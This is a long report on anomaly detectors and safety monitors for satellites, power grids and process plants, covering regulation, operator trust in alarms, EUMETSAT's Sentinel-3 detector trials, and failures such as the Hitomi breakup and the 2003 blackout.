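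Engineers can justify a hand-written rule partly by inspecting it, but they have to rely more on tests to justify a learned detector. Level 3 requires fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from tests alone, a detector would have to catch about 3,000 independent faults without a miss, because a detector that misses one fault in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real faults are too rare to provide that many tests, and simulated faults are useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

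ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by their influence on the safety function, from making decisions within it to having no effect on it. It also sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A detector that only advises operators and runs on equipment separate from the shutdown system is therefore much easier to justify than one that triggers the shutdown.

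NERC's PRC-012-2 standard for remedial action schemes addresses most of the four audit questions. Before putting a scheme into service or changing what it does, a company must submit the design to the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator reviews the design, normally within four months, and the company must resolve any problems before it proceeds. Planners re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. The company must analyse every operation, and every failure to operate, within 120 days. It must test the scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if the scheme's impact is limited. A learned policy would be harder to review in this way because it has no list of trigger conditions.

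The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These systems must log events automatically, and the companies that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The companies must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, who must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

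Six months may be too short for a monitor whose mistakes take a long time to discover, such as a detector that has learned to treat a developing fault as normal. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act could therefore require a utility to log the decisions of a learned detector but not those of a written limit on the same transformer, although other rules may cover the limit.

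Whether a detector counts as a safety component depends largely on its declared purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also covers a component whose failure endangers health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, including these:

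| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detecting grid anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detecting grid anomalies for a human operator to check | No |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage, as one of several safety measures | No |
| Acting as a pressure sensor in a water supply | Yes |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No |

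The two anomaly detectors at the top of the table could be the same software with different declared purposes. For the outage warning, the European Commission reasons that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But a missed outage could still do harm if dispatchers relied on the warnings. The Commission says it may update its examples over time.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including Australia's, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. It recommends that companies learn AI's particular risks, decide whether a proposed use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a failsafe. It also advises against relying on large language models for safety decisions.

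### What utilities can show in 2026

US utilities have been adopting AI faster than regulators have written rules for it. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and did not expect standards to keep up. They suggest that high-consequence uses, such as automatic grid protection, may need fallback and manual modes.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use by utilities. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, so it doesn't show how many utilities have the problem. In T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, a panel said that utilities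 also need to understand why an AI system has flagged a possible defect before they send a crew.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry and gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The commission's concerns include a lack of transparency, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and say whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI.

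These reports should show which systems exist and which policies apply to them, but a utility could file a complete list and still be unable to explain a past alert. The commission could test this by choosing a few past alerts and asking the utility to replay them with the model, data and settings used at the time.

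## Which approach do operators trust, and are they right?

As calculated earlier, a detector that flags 0.3 per cent of normal data would raise about 2,000 false flags a day if EUMETSAT ran it on all 46,000 parameters of a Sentinel-3 satellite. That is about one every 44 seconds, whereas the target in process plants is about one alarm every ten minutes.

To get only one false flag a week, engineers would have to lower the false-flag rate from 0.3 per cent to about one in 4.6 million, and a threshold that strict would miss many real faults. Written limits would raise just as many false flags if all 46,000 were set too close to normal readings. Trollope and colleagues ran their detectors on only a selection of parameters, partly because the full set would have overloaded the team.

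Flags also come in clusters. One instrument on Sentinel-3 cools its infrared detectors to below 80 kelvin (about −193°C). When the cooling stops, temperatures change across the whole spacecraft, and gas escaping from the warming instrument pushes on the satellite enough to change the speed of its reaction wheels. An outlier detector can flag all of these changes. Each flag is correct, but together they can hide the important one, on the cooling equipment. EUMETSAT's software therefore lets engineers name "influencers" for a parameter. If an influencer is already flagged, the software leaves out the parameters that depend on it.

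### Do people ignore an alarm that is often wrong?

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) summarises two ways trust in automation can be badly calibrated, based on Lee and See's 2004 account. People who trust automation too much rely on it in situations it was not designed for, and people who trust it too little reject help they could have used.

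The usual worry about false alarms is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that is often wrong. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting as if there is a fault when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is acting as if there is none when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a monitor often raises false alarms but never misses a fault, its operator should double-check every alarm but can safely ignore the gauges while the monitor is silent.

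*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, and had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range. The range changed in every trial, so checking the gauge took some thought. There were 80 scored 30-second trials, half of which included a failure. One group of eight had no help, and the other three groups had an aid that announced failures aloud. The experimenters set the aid's errors in advance and told the students which kind to expect.

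| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were genuine | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Failures that set off the alarm | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Genuine alarms that students accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Response time after a genuine alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Response time over all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

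Students whose aid raised false alarms still accepted 93 per cent of its genuine alarms, which doesn't fit a simple cry-wolf effect. But they took about four times as long as students with a perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms, and overall they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

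False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students using it could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But their tracking error before any alarm or failure averaged 243, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect aid and 131 in the group with no aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and so may come to see the whole aid as unreliable.

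Students coped better with misses. They caught 95 per cent of the failures that their aid missed, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of students with no aid. Their tracking was worse, with an average error of 182, because they had to watch the gauge themselves.

The experiment supports designing a monitor to miss some faults rather than raise many false alarms only if its operators know that misses are common and can see the raw readings. When a system has 46,000 parameters, nobody can watch the readings that the monitor leaves unflagged. The students also had a failure in every second trial, so checking an alarm was usually worthwhile. A flight controller who has found nothing behind the last thousand flags has much less reason to check the next one, and may ignore it.

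Dixon and colleagues measured what people did, not how much they trusted the aid. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. If so, a team could restore compliance by improving the monitor, but only after operators had seen enough good alerts to trust it again.

### Two detectors on Sentinel-3

In the trial that Trollope and colleagues reported in 2025, EUMETSAT ran a nearest-neighbour detector and an autoencoder side by side on the same four summary values for each orbit. The team found both highly accurate when the training data was well chosen. The nearest-neighbour detector often flagged a change one orbit before the autoencoder did, but this made little practical difference because engineers read the results weekly or monthly.

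It mattered more whether engineers could tell why a detector had flagged something. In one case, the autoencoder flagged two orbits, but a graph of the parameter showed nothing unusual. Engineers could dismiss the flags only after plotting the summary values against the training data, which showed that both orbits were close to normal.

The opposite happened with the regulated voltage whose average fell while its minimum and maximum stayed the same. The nearest-neighbour tool showed each orbit as a coloured dot next to the training data, so engineers could see at once that the flagged orbits had low averages. The autoencoder flagged only one of the orbits, without an explanation that an engineer could easily follow. Trollope and colleagues think the flight control team would probably have dismissed that flag as a mistake, although the change was real.

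The team that used both tools concludes that simpler algorithms may suit operators better, because operators need to understand a flag. An engineer without training in data science can follow the idea of distance to the nearest known readings and check it on a plot. This is the team's judgement, and they did not survey engineers or measure how often each tool's flags led to action. The tools also displayed their results differently, and the team points out that either display would work with either algorithm, so engineers may have been responding partly to the plots.

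One advantage of the autoencoder's display was that it plotted the anomaly score over time next to the parameter. In one case the score rose steadily for two weeks before crossing the threshold. A slow rise like this can show engineers that a part is ageing and that the detector will soon need retraining. Engineers can compare scores over time only if the settings stay the same, because each adjustment makes the score jump.

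### Measuring "paranoia"

The usual scores for machine learning don't show how much of an engineer's time a detector wastes. If a reading differs from the training data, the usual scoring counts the flag as correct, even if an engineer can see that the change is harmless. Trollope and colleagues therefore added a measure that they call paranoia:

paranoia = (harmless novelties + false positives) / (harmless novelties + false positives + anomalies).

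A false positive here is a flag on data that does not really differ from the training data. Suppose a detector raises 100 flags, of which 10 are false positives, 80 are harmless novelties and 10 are anomalies. Its precision at finding novelties is 90 per cent, since the harmless novelties and the anomalies are both new. Its paranoia, the share of flags an engineer would dismiss, is also 90 per cent, made up of the false positives and the harmless novelties.

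The team published no paranoia scores. They had deliberately chosen parameters with known anomalies or a lot of noise, and they changed the autoencoder's settings during the trial, so the scores would not have been a fair measure of either tool. The definition of paranoia also relies on engineers' judgment of which flags are harmless, which can be wrong, as a loose temperature sensor on Sentinel-3A shows.

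### A warning 18 months early

The sensor, on the outside of the satellite, started giving odd readings in November 2020, apparently because it had come loose. Every two months, the satellite turns to calibrate an instrument against the Moon, and each turn pulled the sensor a little further away. The fault became obvious on 16 May 2022, when the readings changed sharply. The nearest-neighbour detector had flagged the odd readings 18 months earlier, in November 2020.

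Trollope and colleagues doubt that the early warning would have helped. The readings soon returned to their earlier range and followed the usual seasonal pattern, so an engineer would probably have dismissed the flags. The engineer might well have attributed the odd winter values to ageing and added them to the training data. The detector would then have treated similar values in 2021 and early 2022 as normal, and the team would still have found the fault only in May 2022.

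The team already knew the answer when it made this judgement about what engineers would have done. But false alarms can do harm that detection scores don't measure, because an early detection has no value if nobody believes it. The paranoia measure would not have helped either, because an engineer who dismissed the flags in 2020 would have counted them as paranoid, which would have worsened the detector's score even though the flags were correct.

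### Making the flags worth reading

The team's main remedy was to build engineers' existing knowledge into the software. For example, the ageing correction cut the share of orbits flagged for one temperature from 100 to 8.87 per cent. Of the 461 orbits still flagged, 457 were rated mild, three moderate and one severe. The software alerts engineers to mild flags only when they make up 30 per cent of the orbits, and to moderate flags at 5 per cent, but a single severe flag triggers an alert. The engineers would therefore have had one orbit to investigate instead of 5,198.

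Engineers traced a week of harmless flags on the regulated voltage to a tiny change. In the flagged orbits, readings were on average one step, or 0.25 millivolts, lower for 3.6 per cent of the orbit. The team simulated a week of data with this variation. Adding the simulated data to the training data would have reduced flagged orbits from 43 to four.

This is close to the mistake that Trollope and colleagues feared with the loose sensor, since both involve training the detector to accept readings it has flagged. But the engineers could explain the voltage change and reproduce it in a simulation before accepting it, whereas with the sensor they would have been guessing that the cause was ageing.

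The team also put off a change that made the detector much more sensitive. They tried adding a fifth value for each orbit, the change in the average since the previous orbit, so that the detector could catch a sudden jump within the normal yearly range. With this value, the detector also raised more paranoid flags, so they decided not to use it until they had reduced those flags.

Combining parameters worked well for finding impacts by tiny meteoroids or debris. An impact should disturb several attitude-control readings at once, whereas a brief rise in one reaction wheel's friction is normal. The team ran the nearest-neighbour detector on 13 of these readings, left out manoeuvres and other planned activities, and reported a possible impact only when at least seven of them were unusual in the same orbit.

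Between April 2019 and June 2024, engineers recorded five suspected minor impacts on the two satellites. The detector found all five, plus nine more candidates with smaller disturbances. Between 36 and 100 per cent of its 14 detections were correct, depending on how many of the nine were real. Even if none were, engineers would have had only nine needless investigations in about five years, so they could take each detection seriously.

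EUMETSAT's team does not consider outlier detectors suitable for the control room yet, because staff there have to react within minutes or hours and have no time for superfluous alerts. The team chose weekly reports for some parameters and monthly ones for others, with checks for debris impacts every orbit or every day. It also suggests a written alternative that needs no learning, in which software on a satellite could apply ordinary limits to the average and standard deviation of readings over each orbit. One temperature on Sentinel-3 often spikes above 25°C while its average stays below 20°C, so a limit on the average could be much tighter than a limit on single readings, and engineers would know exactly why it had triggered.

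### Procedures and AI in a simulated chemical plant

EUMETSAT's trial had no control group. For a controlled comparison, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, built a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, as part of an EU-funded project called Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC). They divided 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. Each person had about an hour of training and then dealt with three faults:

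- A pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while controlling a pump.
- A temperature controller in the heat recovery section failed and set off an alarm flood. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

The first group had paper procedures and alarms with no priority markings. The second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same plus AI support. The AI detected a fault early, described its likely consequences and gave a short list of steps for the current situation. It combined a probability model built from expert knowledge with a learned policy that suggested control settings, so the experiment did not test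 a purely learned system.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 87 participants' results. With the two simpler faults, people with AI support reacted and recovered faster than those with on-screen procedures alone, and had fewer alarms. With the second fault, they also set the pump more accurately. In the alarm flood, the AI made no clear difference to performance. AI support did not significantly change the failure rate in any of the three scenarios.

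Colouring the alarms by priority may have helped more in the flood. Fewer people failed with coloured alarms than without (p = 0.034). If colouring had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 30. But the researchers ran 31 tests between these two groups, so one or two such results would be likely by chance alone.

They also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood, and the models gave different results for which support worked best.

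| Support | Success in the flood, Bayesian network | Success in the flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, uncoloured alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, coloured alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, coloured alarms | 36% | 43% |
| On-screen procedures, coloured alarms and AI | 31% | 45% |

The regression treats the group number, from 1 to 4, as a single quantity, so it assumes a steady trend from one group to the next. The Bayesian network can estimate each group separately, but with only 21 to 23 people per group, a gap of 5 percentage points is about one person. The table therefore gives no good reason to prefer either AI support or paper procedures in an alarm flood. In both models, however, the group with paper procedures and uncoloured alarms did worst.

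### When did people follow the AI?

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants with AI support didn't use it much and kept to the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI.

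Their choice may have been reasonable, because they had just learned the procedures and had no record of the AI's performance. But people who waited until they were short of time lost some of the AI's main advantage, its early warning. Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and choose when to see the AI's suggestions. This would reduce confusion, but it could also delay help with a fault that the operator hasn't noticed.

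Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, looked more closely at six people who had AI support. The one with the most industry experience preferred the on-screen procedures and the one with the least followed the AI alone, but six people are too few to show a pattern. The participant who preferred the procedures failed one of the tasks, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person thought following the AI would have worked better. A questionnaire at the end would therefore have been misleading about how much this person had relied on the AI.

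AI can also help people use written procedures. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25 per cent with the software, and the students preferred having it. The operator still followed a written procedure, so there were no conflicting instructions.

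Most of the people in these experiments were students. A plant operator with 20 years of experience might reject poor advice more quickly, or might keep following a familiar procedure for longer. Amazu and colleagues list the lack of real control room operators as a limitation of their study.

### One grid operator

Evidence from power grids is even thinner. Wenskovitch and colleagues studied a tool that uses a neural network to recommend actions when the loss of one piece of equipment would overload the grid. Dispatchers normally handle such cases with written procedures and their own experience.

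The researchers recorded heart rate, workload and answers to a trust questionnaire. They also measured how long the participant took, how many changes they made to the grid, and how far it remained outside its limits. These measures can distinguish liking the tool from performing better with it. But the pilot had only one participant, so it tested the method and can't show whether dispatchers in general trust such tools or whether that trust is justified.

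Wenskovitch and colleagues identify several reasons dispatchers may be slow to accept a new tool, including the extra work of learning it and the loss of control over decisions. An accurate tool can therefore go unused. A dispatcher working under time pressure may reasonably refuse to learn a new tool that is only slightly better than the current procedure.

### Trusting too much

Operators can also make mistakes by following a monitor or an assistant. In the CISC experiment, people with AI support reported a lower workload, but the detailed results from Abbas and colleagues show that they also scored lower on situation awareness, although the paper's abstract reports the opposite. Abbas and colleagues warn that operators could come to rely too much on the system. If the AI then failed or gave bad advice, the operators would have to take over with a poorer understanding of the plant.

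The experiment was not designed to give any of the four groups bad advice, so it can't show how often people would have followed such advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite Onnasch and colleagues (2014), who found that errors have the worst consequences when automation does most of the work.

Operators can sometimes make fewer errors by following an assistant without checking its advice. Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and an operator who checks its advice catches half of the bad suggestions but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. If every wrong rejection leads to an error, the operator is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for always following the assistant. Checking improves accuracy only if the operator wrongly rejects fewer than about 6 per cent of the good suggestions. An explanation that the operator can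 verify quickly may make that possible, but one that only sounds convincing could lead the operator to accept more bad advice.

People can trust written procedures too much, too. Some CISC participants with uncoloured alarms picked the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm was critical, and went back to the right one only after the first had failed. The group with uncoloured alarms gave its procedures the highest average rating in the alarm flood, 3.62 out of 7, although it was the least likely to succeed according to both models' estimates. The rating differences between groups were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that people rated their procedures lower when they did worse.

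Professional flight controllers can also trust a written procedure too much. In the Columbus close call, they followed a wrong instruction to stop the water flow.

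## What happens when the monitor itself is wrong?

A monitor fails gracefully if people notice the failure in time, its effects stay limited, and the system can return to normal. Spacecraft have a good record of recovering from safe mode. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) describe a database of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. At least 219 of those entries were followed by another entry by the same spacecraft, because each spacecraft has only one last entry. A spacecraft normally has to leave safe mode before it can enter it again, so these spacecraft recovered at least 91 per cent of the time. The true share is probably higher, because some spacecraft may also have recovered from their last recorded entry.

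A blog post on the same data, Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), puts the chance that a spacecraft enters safe mode within 200 days at 60 per cent. If the risk were the same every day, that would mean about one entry every 220 days. Recovering from each entry takes time. NASA's Juno spacecraft went into safe mode in April 2025 during its 71st close approach to Jupiter, and SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reported its return to normal on 10 April. An interruption is more serious for a craft with a low-thrust engine, because the engine may have to run for months without a break for the craft to reach its destination.

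These figures show that a false alarm usually delays a spacecraft's mission without ending it, though they don't show how often safe mode was the right response. The mission is safe only if the craft reaches a state in which it can wait. NASA's ozone-mapping satellite TOMS-EP failed to do so in December 1998, after a brief upset in its electronics triggered safe mode. Robertson, Sabelhaus and colleagues report in *The Recovery of TOMS-EP* that ageing components, unlucky starting conditions and the safe-mode logic together kept the satellite out of its long-term storage mode. It stayed in a mode that used a lot of fuel, so engineers had to rescue it before the fuel ran out.

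### Hitomi: a false rotation and a wrong sign

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* It launched on 17 February 2016 and broke apart on 26 March. JAXA, Japan's space agency, explains the loss in its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016).

Hitomi's safe mode had contained an error for almost four weeks. In late February, the spacecraft extended a long boom, which changed its balance, so the thrusters needed new settings. One program calculated the settings, and an operator from a support company copied them into another, which needed all the negative numbers entered as positive ones. The operator was doing this task for the first time, had no manual and didn't know about the conversion. Someone asked a colleague to run a simulation but didn't explain that the new settings needed checking, and nobody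 checked them. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that the check had been missed.

JAXA gives a simplified example of the effect. Hitomi's software calculated a firing time for each of four thrusters. To turn the satellite in the negative direction, the times should have been 0, 100, 0 and 100, but the wrong signs made them 0, −100, 0 and −100. To save fuel, the software then subtracted the smallest of the four numbers from all of them, which gave 100, 0, 100 and 0. That is the correct pattern for turning in the positive direction, so the thrusters pushed the satellite the same way whichever direction the software commanded.

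Hitomi normally controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, so the error had no effect until it had to use its thrusters. JAXA reconstructed the satellite's last day partly by simulation because Hitomi was often out of contact. All times are in Japan Standard Time.

1. At about 03:22, Hitomi finished turning towards a new target. Its last contact with the ground had ended nine minutes earlier, with everything normal.
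2. At about 04:10, its star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's attitude from the stars, resumed after the Earth had blocked its view. The software reset its estimate of the gyroscope's error. This estimate always jumped after a reset and then settled as star readings came in, but this time the tracker lost its stars almost at once. The estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour.
3. The software therefore calculated that the satellite was rotating, although it was still. It used the reaction wheels to stop the supposed rotation and so started a real one, of one turn every 17 hours or so.
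4. By about 04:14 the tracker was working again, but the software ignored star readings that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, an error of that size builds up in under three minutes.
5. Magnetic devices that normally slow the wheels could not work properly in the wrong attitude. At about 10:00 the wheels held 112 units of angular momentum, close to their limit of 120.
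6. A few minutes later the wheels passed the limit and the software switched to the thruster safe mode. The thrusters sped up the rotation.
7. At about 10:37 the solar panels and the boom broke off. JAXA estimates that the panels could withstand 150 degrees a second, about 25,000 times the earlier rate of rotation.

Hitomi's sun sensor measured the direction of the Sun directly and could have contradicted the false estimate, but the fault check used a direction that the software calculated from that same estimate. The designers had left the sensor out of the check because it was accurate over only 20 degrees, while Hitomi could point up to 30 degrees away from its usual angle to the Sun during normal operation. They feared that including it would cause unnecessary switches to safe mode and reduce observing time.

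JAXA describes an alternative in which a sun sensor with a wider view triggers safe mode when the angle reaches 30 degrees. The angle had reached about 123 degrees by the last contact. If it grew steadily, it passed 30 degrees at around 05:40, almost five hours before the break-up. Entering safe mode then would have used the reaction wheels, switched to a spare computer and reset the false estimate, so the thrusters would not have fired.

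People on the ground also had a chance to act. Hitomi was in contact with ground stations three times between 05:49 and 10:04, for 38 minutes in all, and its data showed a wrong attitude and abnormal temperatures each time. JAXA's engineers had considered an automatic check for long runs of rejected star readings, but decided that ground staff could watch for them. Nobody passed on clear instructions for doing so, and the ground staff took no special action. None of the safeguards stopped the failure, and the satellite was already beyond recovery by the time the safe mode acted.

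### Ninety minutes without alarms

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled while processing an event. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid data, but the software no longer turned those data into alarms. Dispatchers took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

| Time | What happened | What the dispatchers knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | They received no warning that it had stopped |
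| 14:27 | A high-voltage line tripped and reconnected | They had no alarm; a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The main server failed, and a backup took over the stalled software | Only computer staff received an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup failed | Their screens at times took up to 59 seconds to refresh |
| 15:05 | A major line hit a tree and failed | They had no alarm |
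| 15:08 | Computer staff restarted the main server | The alarms were still frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line hit a tree and failed | They had no alarm |
| 15:41 | A third major line hit a tree and failed | They had no working alarms |
| 15:42 | A dispatcher told the computer staff that the alarms were not working | They now knew about the failure |

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) criticises the dispatchers for not recognising the alarm failure for more than 90 minutes, even though no new alarms had arrived. Paper charts made the lack of alarms more convincing, because their pens went on drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. There is no sign that anybody noticed. When the neighbouring utility correctly reported the line that had tripped, the dispatcher decided that the information was wrong or irrelevant because it didn't match FirstEnergy's own display. Hitomi's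 software had rejected correct star readings for a similar reason: they disagreed with the monitor.

The backup server didn't help because it received the same stalled program, and the restart didn't help either. Diagnostic software reported that every program was running. The alarm program was indeed running but produced no alarms. The computer staff did not ask the control room whether the alarms had come back.

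If dispatchers had known about the alarm failure, they could have watched the raw data by hand, though slowly, because their computers still received the readings. By the time they knew, three major lines were out of service and they considered the grid too precarious for a full restart of the control system. The blackout that followed cut off fifty million people in eight US states and parts of Canada, according to CBS News' *Anatomy Of A Blackout*. The lines went out because they struck overgrown trees while carrying less than their rated power, but the alarm failure took away much of the time dispatchers had to reduce the load on the remaining lines.

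### Too many alarms, and procedures that don't fit

Unlike FirstEnergy's dispatchers, who had no alarms, the operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had far too many. In the 11 minutes before an explosion there on 24 July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood in the process industry's guidance.

The number of alarms was only part of the problem. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The displays gave no overview of the process, so operators could not easily see that the alarms were inconsistent with the valve's reported position. The company had earlier modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

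This failure passed the first test in a narrow sense, because the operators knew something was wrong, but they could not tell from the alarms what it was. The plant also had a safe state, since the staff could have shut the unit down, but they tried to keep it running. A safe state limits the damage only if a person or an automatic device triggers it in time. An alarm flood makes it harder for a person to decide to shut down, because each new alarm gives them another small repair to try first.

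A written procedure can also fail when every alarm and sensor is working, if its writers did not foresee the event. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. They filmed up to 11 crews from each of two nuclear plants on training simulators and analysed 38 cases.

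The crews faced versions of two emergencies. In one, coolant leaked from the reactor's high-pressure system into a connected system built for lower pressure. In the other, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat from the reactor. The crews had detailed emergency procedures, written after Three Mile Island to reduce the need for diagnosis. Even so, Roth and colleagues found several situations that the procedures did not fully cover. In these, the crews worked out for themselves what was happening in the plant and planned a response.

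Suppose a procedure sends a crew to the steps for a leak inside the reactor building, but the coolant is escaping through a pipe that leads outside. Adding water is still the right first step, because it keeps the reactor covered. But the crew must also find and close off the leak, or the added water will escape the same way. A crew that understands why the water level is falling will start looking for the valve before the procedure tells it to.

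The researchers chose emergencies that would be hard to understand, so the study doesn't show how often procedures fall short in ordinary use. It does weaken one argument for having software carry out the procedures, because a program that followed the same steps perfectly would have lacked what the crews added.

### How a learned detector fails without anyone noticing

Investigators could trace the Hitomi and FirstEnergy failures event by event. A learned detector, however, can become useless while still running, producing scores and passing every check on its software.

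When a machine's normal behavior drifts, a learned detector usually raises false alarms before it starts missing faults. Suppose a motor drew 9 to 11 amps during the detector's training, and a lighter load has since reduced its healthy current to 7 to 9 amps. The detector first flags the healthy motor's current as too low. Operators get tired of these false alarms and mute flags for low current. A fault then adds 2 amps, which returns the current to between 9 and 11, and the detector scores it as normal.

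Retraining removes the false alarms but can hide a slow fault. Suppose engineers retrain a detector every month on the previous month's data, and it raises an alert when a bearing is 3°C hotter than last month's average. If wear heats the bearing by 0.5°C a month, the detector never raises an alert, even after two years, when the bearing is 12°C hotter than when it was new. Without retraining, the detector would have raised an alert within about six months. If engineers had mistaken the flags on Sentinel-3A's loose temperature sensor for signs of ageing and retrained the detector, the flags could have disappeared in the same way.

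Missing data can make equipment look healthier than the real readings would. Many programs need a value for every input, so engineers may fill a gap with the last good reading or with the average from the training data. In a PCA model, which measures each reading as a distance from its normal average, a missing value filled with the average becomes zero and adds nothing to the T-squared score, whatever the equipment is doing. If a fault destroys the sensor that would have revealed it, the score may fall. The monitor therefore has to report a missing input as a fault, separately from the score.

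Classifiers have a further weakness, because they can be most confident about readings unlike any in their training data. Dymond gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which was highly certain of winning the one game it lost to a champion until a pivotal move changed the game. The formula that many classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities helps to explain why. With two classes, it is

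probability of "healthy" = 1 / (1 + *e*^*d*),

where *d* is the score for "faulty" minus the score for "healthy". Suppose a classifier has learned from bearings between 40 and 80°C that *d* = (temperature − 60) / 5. At 50°C it gives a probability of 88 per cent that the bearing is healthy, and at 70°C a probability of 12 per cent. If the sensor breaks and reports −40°C, *d* is −20 and the probability of "healthy" rises to 99.9999998 per cent. The broken sensor gets the most confident approval of all. A detector based on distance from past readings, such as IMS or a nearest-neighbour method, would flag −40°C at once.

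Dymond divides the remedies into passive ones, in which the model detects its own uncertainty and alerts the operator, and active ones, in which engineers update the model on the unfamiliar data. For a safety monitor, the passive remedy should come first, because an active update, like any retraining, can hide a developing fault.

### What the tests on satellites found

Airbus Defence and Space tested learned detectors on recorded data from a constellation of four satellites with the same platform design. A model trained on data from one satellite's pitch and roll sensor lost more than half its performance when the team tried it on another satellite. The team suspects differences in the scale of the readings and inconsistent labels, but could not rule out that the model did not generalise.

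Fitting the models onto hardware suitable for a satellite caused further losses. The team had to store the network's numbers with less precision, which cut the performance of the same sensor's model by about 30 per cent. Retraining it at the lower precision reduced the loss only to about 25 per cent. A model that monitored the solar panels initially lost about 50 per cent, but retraining recovered nearly all of it. Because the detector that would fly differs from the one tested on a desktop computer, engineers have to repeat the tests on the final hardware.

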